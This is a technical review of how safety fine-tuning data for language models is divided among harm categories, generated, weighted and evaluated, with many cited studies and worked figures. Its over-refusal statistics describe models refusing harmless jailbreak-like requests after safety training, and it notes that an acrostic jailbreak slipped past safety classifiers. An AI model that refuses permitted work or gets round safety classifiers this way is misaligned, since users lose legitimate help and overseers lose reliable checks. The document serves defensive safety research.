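Human trafficking had no safe examples, and its share of safe replies fell to 3.6 per cent after direct fine-tuning. But the training hadn't worked even for the four categories with their own examples, which didn't improve and on average did slightly worse than the other 15. The result for human trafficking therefore doesn't show that missing examples left a weak spot. Hashemzadeh and colleagues used only the safe replies, with no ordinary instructions, and the resulting model mostly gave irrelevant answers. Bianchi and colleagues got good results from a similar number of safety examples when they mixed them with 20,000 ordinary instructions.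 With 8,000 safe replies, direct fine-tuning did bring the four trained categories up to between 71 and 79 per cent, but Hashemzadeh and colleagues don't report how that model did on the other 15.

SafeMoE-4 is better evidence, and it suggests strong transfer. Hashemzadeh and colleagues first trained four small add-on modules on harmful replies, one for each category. They then used the safe examples to train a router, which chooses the modules to apply to each token. The categories without safe examples ended up slightly safer than those with them. The design is unusual because the model keeps modules that can produce harmful text, so the result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

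Drugs and weapons was the weakest category in SafeMoE-4 even though it had its own examples. With 20 safe examples per category, 56 per cent of replies in this category were safe. The share rose to 73 per cent with 50 examples and stayed there with 100 and 200. Too few examples may explain the 56 per cent, but something else must have kept the share from rising above 73 per cent. The share of safe replies on human trafficking, which had no examples of its own, kept rising over the same range, from 65.6 to 81.7 per cent.

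Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and concluded that protection against attacks on disabled people is much weaker than protection against attacks on racial and religious groups. They suggest this is because safety datasets concentrate on groups that get more public attention and have few examples about others. They say that they can't verify this from the models' behaviour, and they didn't examine or change any training data.

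The weakness itself is also less general than they suggest. In their results for 13 demographic groups, a disability group was clearly the worst only for Airavata-7B, an Indian model. It gave unsafe replies to 9 per cent of toxic prompts about mental disability and to between 2.6 and 5.7 per cent of those about other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate of unsafe replies was highest for prompts about Jewish people (0.59 per cent) and lowest for those about mental disability (0.05 per cent).

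Differences this small also depend on which model judges the replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge model rated 0.11 per cent of all replies unsafe and another rated 1.12 per cent unsafe. The audit gives developers a good reason to count their examples on disability, which red-team data may well underrepresent, but it doesn't show that adding more would help.

### Three reasons a category can be weak

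A high unsafe rate in a category could mean that the model was trained on too few examples, that the test requests are harder than those in other categories, or that people disagree about what a safe reply is. Adding examples is a reliable remedy only in the first case.

Data from OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate these causes by looking at category sizes. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report the following shares of safety-related prompts:

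| Category | Share of prompts, per cent |
|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 67.1 |
| Hate | 13.7 |
| Sensitive information | 9.8 |
| Erotic content | 9.4 |

These shares appear to describe the roughly 9,000 ChatGPT prompts used for testing, not the training data, so they can't show whether having fewer training examples in a category led to worse results.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of the same model with equal amounts of safety training. One learned either to comply or to refuse, while the other learned to give as much help as the safety policy allows, which they call safe completion. The safe-completion version did better on ambiguous requests about illicit behaviour and on openly malicious requests involving hate, but slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The results for a category can therefore change noticeably even when the amount of training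 stays the same.

Much of the difficulty in the illicit category comes from dual-use requests, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues give two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. Most of the dual-use prompts in their test fell in the illicit category, so a comparison with hate or erotic content would partly measure how ambiguous the requests are. More examples might help, but only if they resemble the ambiguous requests that the model gets wrong. Adding 500 blatant requests for bomb instructions would make the category look well covered but probably wouldn't correct those errors.

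A policy change can alter a model's evaluation results even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's earlier rules required models to refuse requests that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. Under the newer rules, the test is whether the reply would make harmful action materially easier, so a model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use. A judge applying the old rules might mark that reply as a failure.

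Some published categories are disputed. The list that Park and colleagues used treats tailored financial advice as a harm, and one of its harmful prompts asks for a plan to put all of a person's savings into one fashionable stock. Some developers would want the model to refuse, while others would want it to explain the risk and help with a better plan. If the training examples follow one view and the judge follows the other, adding more examples will raise the measured unsafe rate.

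### An experiment to tell them apart

To find out why a category is weak, a developer could train three versions of the same starting model. One uses the existing training set. Another adds 200 examples in the weak category, and the last adds 200 examples from well-covered categories. The last version is needed because any 200 extra examples might help. The two sets of added examples should match in wording, attack style and quality of reply, and both enlarged training sets should get the same number of training updates. Each version needs several training runs, so that chance differences between runs don't look like effects of the data.

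The test should include a stronger category for comparison, with requests of similar difficulty. One way to match them is to give all the requests to several other models and pair requests from the two categories that get unsafe replies about equally often. Ideally, those models would have had similar amounts of training in both categories, since otherwise the matching could remove the effect the experiment is meant to detect. At least two judges should then grade every reply under both a strict and a permissive version of the policy, with people checking a sample.

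| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | Adding examples in the weak category helps clearly more than adding the same number elsewhere |
| Harder requests | The gap remains after the category gets more examples, but shrinks when the test compares requests of similar difficulty |
| Disputed policy | The unsafe rate for the same replies changes sharply with the policy or the judge |

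More than one of these results may appear, because a category can be short of examples and have hard requests too.

The two-category formula gives a rough idea of how large the experiment must be. In the set with 450 examples in one category and 50 in the other, with t at 0.5, the small category has an unsafe rate of 16 per cent. Adding 200 examples to the small category would lower that rate to 4.2 per cent, while adding them to the large category would lower it to 8.2 per cent. A developer who tested each model on a separate sample of requests would need about 570 per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the developer added only 50 examples, the rates would be 11.5 and 13.5 per cent, and detecting the difference would take about 4,000 requests per model. SORRY-Bench has ten plain requests in each category, far too few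 for either comparison.

A similar experiment can show whether a category in which the model already does well still needs its own examples. The developer replaces all of that category's examples with examples from other categories, keeping the total the same, and retrains the model. If the unsafe rate in the category hardly changes, the model can learn most of its safe behavior there from the other categories, and some of the category's share of the data can go to one where the model does worse. The developer should also read the replies, because a model trained without self-harm examples might still avoid dangerous answers but respond to every mention of suicide with a bare refusal.

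With a list of 44 categories, testing each one this way would take 44 sets of training runs, which few developers could afford. It makes sense to start with the categories where a failure would do the most damage. Before paying for any of these runs, a developer can rule out a policy dispute by regrading existing replies under a second version of the policy, which needs no training.

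## Filling thin categories and weighting the mixture

A developer who decides that self-harm needs its own examples still has to choose how many to include, which requires a rule for turning judgements about categories into counts. If there are too few examples, the developer also needs a way to make new ones.

### Four ways to divide 1,000 examples

The usual rules for dividing a budget all fit one formula. Give each category k a weight w_k, and set

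n_k = N · w_k / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K).

A category's weight can be its size in the pool, the same number for every category, a severity score, or the rate at which the current model gives unsafe replies in that category. The table shows how each choice divides a budget of 1,000 examples, given an invented pool of 10,000 usable ones.

| | Hate speech | Fraud | Weapons | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
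| Examples in the pool | 5,500 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Severity score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Current unsafe rate, per cent | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Budget in proportion to the pool | 550 | 300 | 120 | 30 |
| Budget in equal shares | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Budget by severity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Budget by observed failures | 100 | 200 | 200 | 500 |

A random draw divides the budget among categories roughly in proportion to their share of the pool, so this rule needs no category labels. It works well when the pool resembles what users will ask. Red-team data seldom does, and here self-harm gets only 30 examples because few people wrote prompts about it.

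Equal shares need labels but no further judgement, and they protect small categories from neglect. In the experiments of Pham and colleagues, drawing evenly across categories did slightly better than drawing at random at most sizes. The drawback is that each harm's share depends on how finely the list divides it.

Adding examples to a thin category matters more when transfer is weaker. Under the illustrative formula for unsafe rates, increasing the number of self-harm examples from 30 to 250 out of 1,000 would lower the unsafe rate for self-harm from 3.2 to 1.6 per cent if t is 0.5, and from 43 to 11 per cent if t is 0.1.

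Severity scores let a developer assign more examples to categories where one failure could do the most damage. The three severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF are a possible starting point, but any scores are judgements, and the division is sensitive to them. Raising the score for weapons from 4 to 8 would give weapons 571 examples and cut self-harm from 300 to 214. The model may also refuse nearly all weapons requests already, in which case most of those examples would add little.

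Weighting by failures avoids that waste, but works only once a model refuses some requests and not others. A base model that answers almost everything fails at similar rates in every category, so the rule gives nearly equal shares. The rates are also noisy. If a model gives unsafe replies to five of 50 fraud requests, the measured rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 21 per cent. A high rate may also come from harder requests or a disputed policy, which more examples may not fix.

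An average failure rate for a category such as hate speech can also hide failures within it. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested 14 models and found that defence rates within a single model varied by up to 42 per cent depending on which group an attack targeted. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model on targeted DPO pairs, and the protection carried over to groups absent from the training data. A developer may therefore not need a quota for every group.

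A sensible compromise is to guarantee each serious category a minimum number of examples and divide the rest in proportion to failures. With a minimum of 100, the four categories would get 160, 220, 220 and 400 examples. The minimum keeps a category from losing its examples just because the model happened to pass a small test.

### Making the missing examples

Even the compromise calls for 400 self-harm examples, but the pool has only 300. The easiest remedy is to repair examples that have a good request but a bad reply, and there may be many of these. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o mini check two popular sources of DPO pairs. It judged 82.2 per cent of the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, because "preferred" there means only the safer of two replies. It judged 87.2 per cent of the rejected replies in Anthropic's HH-RLHF safe.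 Kumar and colleagues discarded the faulty pairs, but a developer short of self-harm examples could keep the requests and have a model write new replies.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, used a model to correct a shortage of refusals in their dataset for training guard models, which classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe but don't talk to users. Mistral-7B had written most of the replies and had complied with many harmful requests. They therefore prompted Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 safe replies, using strategies such as refusing directly, explaining the possible consequences or offering another kind of help. These account for 30 per cent of the dataset's request-reply pairs.

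Guard models trained with the new refusals did only slightly better on outside tests, with an average F1 score of 0.808 compared with 0.803 without them. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) On the AEGIS2.0 test set, the models did slightly better without the refusals. The refusals also addressed a shortage of one type of reply rather than a shortage in a harm category. Ghosh and colleagues were still collecting examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors.

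If the requests themselves are missing, a language model can write them, but without guidance it tends to repeat itself. *Data Advisor* (2024), from the University of Southern California and Amazon, tries to prevent this. The method starts with a few seed requests and repeats three steps. First, a model summarises the data so far as a list of harms, with no more than five words per line. The model is then shown the list and asked to name a category that is not on it, such as cyberbullying. Finally, a generator writes a request on that subject, such as one about spreading online rumours about someone. Its prompt includes a few earlier requests and an instruction not to reuse their words. The new harm is added to the list before the next round.

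Each cycle produced ten requests, so the set of 10,000 took about 1,000 cycles. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the requests, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B wrote safe replies. For comparison, the researchers made another 10,000 requests with Self-Instruct, a standard method that shows the generator earlier examples without a summary or a gap to fill. They added each set to 9,000 ordinary instructions and trained the 7-billion-parameter base versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Falcon on each mixture.

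They tested the models on CatQA, which has 50 harmful questions in each of 11 categories, and on 700 BeaverTails questions in 14 categories. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled safe.

| | CatQA | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, range over three models, per cent | 26.4–47.3 | 50.7–57.0 |
| Average gain with Self-Instruct, points | 41.5 | 26.7 |
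| Average gain with Data Advisor, points | 51.6 | 31.3 |

Data Advisor did as well as Self-Instruct or better in every category. On CatQA, its largest advantages were 24 points for economic harm and 20 points each for adult content, child abuse and illegal activity. On BeaverTails, its largest advantages were 28 points for terrorism and organised crime and 22 for violence. These gaps are large, but each category has only about 50 questions, so 24 points is about 12 replies. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were also 1.6 points higher than with Self-Instruct.

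It is less clear that better coverage of harms caused the gain. The Self-Instruct requests were very repetitive. At most 42 per cent of their eight-word sequences were distinct, compared with 91.8 per cent for Data Advisor. Wu and colleagues found that varied wording alone roughly doubled the benefit of a safety set, so some of Data Advisor's advantage may come from its instruction to avoid earlier words. A fairer test would give Self-Instruct the same instruction.

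The method is also better at finding absent categories than thin ones. The summary records which harms have appeared but not how often, so a harm with three examples looks the same as one with 3,000. Asking for something new each time also steers the model away from common harms. By the later cycles, it proposed missing categories such as "Conceptual Discombobulation" and "Moral Dilemma Inducing". About a quarter of its proposals weren't new, and 16 per cent of its summaries contained errors. A developer who knows the data has too few self-harm examples can skip the first two steps and give the generator that category directly, with subtopics to keep the requests varied.

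The experiments in *Data Advisor* used models of at most 7 billion parameters and no more than 10,000 examples. Later systems have more advanced ways of choosing what to generate. For instance, the system built by Saha and colleagues generates requests that target the weaknesses of the model being trained, rather than categories missing from a list.

### Weighting the examples that exist

A developer who can't make new examples for a thin category can give the existing ones more influence. Resampling draws them more often, while reweighting draws them as often as before but multiplies their contribution to the loss. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic versions of the two for DPO, but it balanced whole tasks, such as coding, general helpfulness and harmlessness, not categories of harm.

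Their method first trains a specialist model on each task alone and records its loss on every example. It then trains one general model on all the tasks. Write L(θ, z) for the general model's loss on example z and L(θ_i, z) for the loss of the specialist for task i. The excess loss is

E_i(z) = max( L(θ, z) − L(θ_i, z), 0 ).

The method averages the excess loss on each task and trains the general model to minimise the largest of these averages. At each step, it shifts weight towards the tasks on which the general model is furthest behind the specialists.

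Using the excess instead of the plain loss keeps the method from giving extra weight to tasks that are simply hard. To apply this to harms, suppose the general model has a loss of 0.60 on fraud and 0.40 on self-harm, while the specialists have 0.58 and 0.20. Self-harm gets more weight because its excess is 0.20, compared with 0.02 for fraud. Fraud has the higher loss, but even a specialist does little better on it.

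Corrado and colleagues built an 11-task test to show where reweighting performs poorly. One task was harmlessness, with 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF. The other ten were copies of the same 250 coding pairs, which the method treated as separate tasks. Reweighting takes the same number of examples from every task, whatever their weights. In one pass of 12,500 examples, the model therefore trained on only about 12,500 / 11 ≈ 1,136 harmlessness pairs. A high weight made each of these pairs count for more but didn't add any of the remaining pairs to the training. Training also used ten-elevenths of its computation on coding examples, even when their weights were close to zero.

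Resampling raised the chance of drawing harmlessness pairs, so the model saw many more of them. Resampling quickly reached almost 100 per cent non-toxic replies on Toxigen, a test of hateful text, while reweighting peaked at 90 per cent. The test is deliberately extreme, but a long list of harm categories could create the same problem, because with 44 categories and equal draws, each would supply only one example in 44, whatever its weight.

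In a more ordinary test with three tasks, the average score over five benchmarks was 54.4 for reweighting, 53.2 for resampling and 51 for simply pooling the data. But pooling gave 99.9 per cent non-toxic replies, compared with 99.8 for resampling and 95.9 for reweighting. The gains in average score came from helpfulness and coding, so this is weak evidence that adaptive weights make a model safer.

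The same experiments show that neither proportional nor equal shares are reliably better for whole tasks. Equal sampling raised the average from 49.4 to 53.2 when the tasks were helpfulness and harmlessness. It lowered the average from 51 to 45 when the tasks also included coding and the helpfulness set was different.

Using the method across harm categories is an extrapolation. Tasks such as helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, whereas learning to refuse fraud usually helps with other harms, so there may be less to balance. Thin categories are also a problem, because a specialist trained on 30 self-harm examples could nearly memorise them. Its very low loss would make the general model look much worse by comparison, and resampling would then keep repeating the same examples. Filling 250 places with those 30 would show the model each one about eight times, but no new self-harm requests.

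The order of the examples offers another way to get more from existing data. Kumar and colleagues scored each DPO pair by comparing the untrained model's own reply, ŷ, with the safe reply y⁺ and the unsafe reply y⁻:

m = cos( e(ŷ), e(y⁺) ) − cos( e(ŷ), e(y⁻) ),

where e turns a reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A high score means that the model already tends towards the safe reply. They trained on the easiest third of the pairs first and the hardest third last, and replaced the DPO reference model after each stage. With 75 per cent of the pairs, this matched the safety of ordinary DPO on the full set. A developer could use it alongside any rule for dividing the budget.

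### Selecting examples without harm categories

Every rule so far, except random sampling, depends on categories that people defined. Three methods from 2026 instead choose examples by how the model represents them, how often the model fails on them, and how much they resemble the data that customers may later use for fine-tuning.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* that human categories can separate requests that a model treats as nearly the same. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers, recorded the activity of Mistral-7B-Instruct at the end of each prompt, and found that prompts from different families of attack often produced similar activity. They reduced the activity to 25 dimensions, which kept 73 per cent of the variation, and then picked prompts one at a time, always taking the one farthest from its nearest neighbour among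 those already chosen.

They compared this with random selection, using 50 to 100 prompts, and counted explicit refusals on two sets of 2,000 adversarial requests. With 100 selected prompts, the model refused 498 requests from WildJailbreak, compared with 461 with 100 random prompts. On the other set, it refused 940, compared with 905. The selected prompts did better at every number of prompts tested, but never by more than 37 refusals. On the second set, going from 90 to 100 random prompts added 110 refusals, so careful selection helped only about as much as three extra random prompts.

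Kang and colleagues conclude that this beats selection by surface categories, but they compared it only with random draws. A draw with equal numbers from each attack family would have been the natural comparison. The prompts also differ mainly in attack style, so the result is little evidence on whether a model's own representations should replace categories such as fraud and self-harm.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) selected the requests that a model fails most often. They took 5,000 adversarial harmful requests from WildJailbreak and had two Llama chat models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, answer each one 64 times. Three classifiers voted on whether each reply was harmful. The researchers kept the requests that drew both harmful and safe replies, about 2,400 per model, and used one of the model's own safe replies to each as the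 training target. They then trained each model on either the hardest half or a random half, with and without an equal number of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak and refusal rates on its harmless requests, all in per cent.

| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: harmless requests refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: harmless requests refused |
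|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hardest half plus harmless | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random half plus harmless | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

Without harmless requests in the training data, the models refused almost everything that looked like a jailbreak, and the choice of half hardly mattered. When harmless requests were included, the hardest half lowered the attack success rate by about three points more than the random half but raised over-refusal by 14 to 19 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that models learn finer distinctions from the easier requests in the random half. A developer who divides the budget by failure rates may face the same trade-off, so they should measure over-refusal after each round.

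The method also drops requests that always get harmful replies, because the model never writes a safe reply to train on. The larger model had only five such requests and the smaller had eight, but a model with no safety training could have far more. Another model would then have to write the safe replies.

When companies let customers fine-tune their models, that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether refusals last longer if the safety data is unlike the customer's data. They trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus safe replies to BeaverTails requests. They selected 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples from a pool of 7,774, choosing those most similar to the later fine-tuning data, those least similar, or a random sample. They measured similarity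 with the internal representations of a model that had no safety training.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies after further fine-tuning on Alpaca's instructions or SAMSum's chat summaries.

| Model and later data | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
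| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

They also fine-tuned the models on 100 list-style instructions and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Across all 16 comparisons without extra defences, the least similar examples gave a lower unsafe rate than the most similar ones in 15, by about five points on average. They beat a random sample by about three points on average. Using all the examples did better than using the 5,000 least similar ones in seven of eight cases, so selecting by similarity makes sense only when the budget is too tight to use every usable example.

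The method of Hsiung and colleagues requires a provider to predict well what customers will train on, and it could reduce coverage of some harms. If the provider expects medical conversations, dropping the safety examples most similar to them might remove many about drugs and self-harm. Setting a minimum for each category first, then applying the similarity rule within categories, would limit that risk.

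### How one developer combines the rules

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company combined coverage, failures and a fixed share in training an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained one version for reasoning and coding and another for safety and general alignment, then merged them by distillation, in which a final model learns to imitate both.

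The developers covered every harm area in their policy when they built the supervised fine-tuning data for the safety version. They trained a model, searched for prompts that made it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the next round of data. This loop resembles Data Advisor's but targets failures instead of missing topics. Safety examples made up 1.6 per cent of the final fine-tuning set.

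Reinforcement learning came next, in which the model writes its own replies, a judge scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The safety tasks again covered all the harm categories, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. The developers dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably. Safety had a fixed weight of 5 per cent in the whole mixture. Reflection AI doesn't compare this with other shares, so it may not be the best one, and gives no rule for dividing the tasks among harm categories.

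The measured changes show the familiar trade-off. All are relative changes, not percentage points.

| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3 per cent | −10.5 per cent |
| Distillation | −4.4 per cent | +9.9 per cent |

If each change is measured relative to the previous stage, the final model refused harmful requests about 3.5 per cent more often than it did after supervised fine-tuning and complied with harmless ones about 1.6 per cent less often. Distillation undid most of the over-refusal and about half of the gain in safety. A developer who tuned the safety share by looking only at the model after reinforcement learning would overestimate both effects in the final model.

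Model size also mattered. In earlier trials with the same data and recipe, enlarging the safety version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7 per cent and lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1 per cent. A mixture tuned on a small model may therefore be too cautious or too permissive for a larger one.

In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Across the 15 harm categories, the rate for harmful requests ranged from 83.3 per cent for biological weapons to 96 per cent for adult sexual content. The scoring counts any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even one that leaves out the dangerous details, so some of those failures may be harmless. Still, biological weapons is the category to look at first when planning the next round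 of examples, because of both its severity and its failure rate.

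## Checking the trained model category by category

Reflection AI calculated a separate rate for each harm category, which showed that Beam was weakest on biological weapons. Beam's overall rate of 88.9 per cent does not reveal this weakness. A developer who has changed how a training set is divided needs the same breakdown, since a large change in one small category may barely move the overall figure.

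### What an average can hide

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful requests and gets these results:

| Category | Test requests | Unsafe replies | Unsafe rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 500 | 10 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 300 | 9 | 3 |
| Weapons | 150 | 6 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 50 | 20 | 40 |

The model gave 45 unsafe replies, so the overall attack success rate is 4.5 per cent, which looks good. But this figure weights each category by its number of test requests, and self-harm has only 50. Averaging the four category rates instead gives

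(2 + 3 + 4 + 40) / 4 = 12.25 per cent.

The overall failure rate can fall even while the weak category gets worse. If more training cut the fraud failures from 10 to 5 but raised the self-harm failures from 20 to 24, the overall rate would fall to 4.4 per cent, while the average of the category rates would rise to 14 per cent.

Weighting by counts makes sense when the test has the same mix of requests as real use, because the result then estimates how often harmful requests succeed in practice. The average over categories depends on how finely the list divides each harm, and a long list can hide a bad result. For example, with one category at 40 per cent and 43 others at 2 per cent, the average is only 2.9 per cent. The average may also include categories that the developer doesn't want the model to refuse. When Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on their 44 categories, most models readily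 gave legal advice, while average compliance was only 9 to 11 per cent for harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes. A developer who allows legal advice should leave it out of the average, and should still look at each category's own rate.

Unsafe rates can differ widely between categories. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pools results from several AI systems. On plain requests, the unsafe rate ranged from 1.56 per cent for violent crimes to 20.31 per cent for sexual content. With jailbreaks, the range narrowed to between 14.78 per cent for child sexual exploitation and 22.66 per cent for intellectual property, and the rate for sexual content fell slightly, to 17.67 per cent. Testing with plain requests may therefore reveal different weak categories from testing with jailbreaks.

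The category with the fewest unsafe replies can still have the most harmful ones. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four large models on Chinese requests in seven risk categories. Under attack, illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate, at 18.3 per cent, but the highest share of replies that would be of practical use to a wrongdoer, at 13.3 per cent.

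Attack style made a much larger difference than category in that study. Average unsafe rates ranged from 18 to 24 per cent across the seven categories, but from about 6 to 91 per cent across 21 attack styles. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also found much more variation between attack styles than between topics, and the most effective style differed from model to model. In SORRY-Bench, GPT-4o complied with 30 per cent of the plain instructions, but with 95 per cent of the same instructions after they were rewritten using a persuasion technique called misrepresentation. A grid of results with categories in the rows and attack styles in the columns helps to distinguish weakness in a particular category from weakness to an attack style that works across topics.

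### How many test requests a category needs

A category with no unsafe replies may still be weak if the test was small. If the true unsafe rate is u and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − u)^n. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of u that makes this chance 5 per cent:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for the same problem in medicine, where a small trial has ended without any patient suffering a side effect.

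| Test requests, all with safe replies | Highest plausible unsafe rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 50 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 300 | 1 |

A model that refuses all ten of SORRY-Bench's plain self-harm requests could still answer one in four such requests unsafely. Pham and colleagues used 700 BeaverTails test requests, about 50 for each of the 14 categories, so a model with no failures in one category could still answer up to 6 per cent of such requests unsafely. These limits hold with 95 per cent confidence for one category at a time. To have the same confidence about all 14 categories at once, a developer who saw no failures would have to allow for an unsafe response rate of up to about 11 per cent in each.

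Small tests can also make a category look weak when it isn't. If a model's true unsafe rate is 5 per cent in all 44 SORRY-Bench categories and each is tested with ten requests, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one category will show three or more failures. The developer should therefore retest the worst category with new requests before adding training examples to it.

When there are some failures, the usual error bar for a measured rate û is

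û ± 1.96 · √( û(1 − û) / n ).

This works badly in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it shrinks to nothing when a model passes or fails every item, which wrongly suggests certainty. They also argue that the size of a whole benchmark can't justify the formula for its parts, because each sub-task needs its own error bar. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

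( û + z²/2n ± z · √( û(1 − û)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For two failures in 50, the usual formula gives a range from −1.4 to 9.4 per cent, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 1.1 to 13.5 per cent. Resampling the test results, a method called the bootstrap, is no cure. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), nominal 95 per cent bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 69 per cent of the time with 15 test items, compared with 96 per cent for Wilson intervals.

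Rewording the same few requests doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers behind *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) expanded each original request into roughly 600 prompts, but several of their harm subcategories had fewer than ten originals. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse many of the others. With c prompts per original and a correlation ρ between their results, M prompts are worth only about

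M / ( 1 + (c − 1) · ρ )

independent ones. Six originals with 600 versions each make 3,600 prompts, but even a correlation of 0.1 reduces their value to about 59.

Testing each of 44 categories with 300 separate requests would require writing 13,200 requests, more than most developers can manage. A smaller set could have 300 for each of the six most serious categories and 50 for each of the other 38, for a total of 3,700.

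### When the judge is the weak point

Mistakes by the model that judges the replies can also create or hide differences between categories. Let s be the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is u, the measured rate is

u · s + (1 − u) · f.

Suppose 20 per cent of the model's replies are unsafe in each of two categories, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe replies in each. If it catches 90 per cent of unsafe replies in the first category but only 50 per cent in the second, the measured rates are 19.6 and 11.6 per cent. The developer would then direct new examples to the first category even though the true rates are equal.

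Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, with human labels. Five of the researchers labelled ten models' replies to 1,000 requests from Egida as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three reading each reply. Excluding uncertain cases, the five agreed with Llama Guard 77.67 per cent of the time on average, with individual rates from 74 to 81 per cent. Agreement was strong on weapons, cybercrime, hate and self-harm, but weaker on fake news and misinformation. A low attack success rate on misinformation is therefore less reliable than the same rate on weapons.

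The researchers see the result as support for Llama Guard, partly because the human raters agreed with each other only 75.48 per cent of the time. But three people read each reply, and if the figure counts only the cases in which all three agreed, it is a stricter measure than agreement between one person and the judge. A disagreement rate of more than a fifth is also large compared with the differences developers often want to measure, such as a fall from 8 to 5 per cent.

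Raw agreement can also overstate how consistent judges are. Two judges who each marked 90 per cent of replies safe at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, corrected for chance agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had six language models judge the same English replies. On violence and other overt harms, the judges agreed 92 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On advice and automated decisions in fields such as finance, they agreed 74 per cent of the time, but alpha was −0.04. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Adding more judges won't settle that disagreement, because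 it is about policy.

Disguised, or adversarial, requests make replies harder to judge in every category. Yang and colleagues compared seven safety classifiers with reference labels produced by stronger models and spot-checked by experts. On plain requests, most classifiers disagreed with the labels less than 8 per cent of the time in most categories. On adversarial requests, six of the seven disagreed between 14 and 24 per cent of the time in every category. The seventh, PolyGuard, marked so many safe replies as unsafe that even on plain requests it disagreed with 32 per cent of the labels for unethical content and 95 per cent of those for violence and terrorism.

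The classifiers did worst on acrostics, which spread a message over the beginnings of successive lines. One acrostic attack, among the most effective in the study, drew unsafe replies about 70 per cent of the time, but no classifier caught more than 14 per cent of those replies. Using one of these classifiers to judge the replies could therefore make the attack look nearly harmless.

Training a judge on human labels can help a great deal. Xie and colleagues collected 7,040 labels on whether a reply complied with a request and used 2,640 of them to fine-tune judges. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Llama Guard 2 scored 0.39, though it was built for the slightly different task of classifying content as safe or unsafe, and a search for refusal phrases scored 0.37.

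Whichever judge a developer chooses, people should check a sample of its decisions in each serious category. The sample has to include replies that the judge marked safe, because any failures it missed will be among them.

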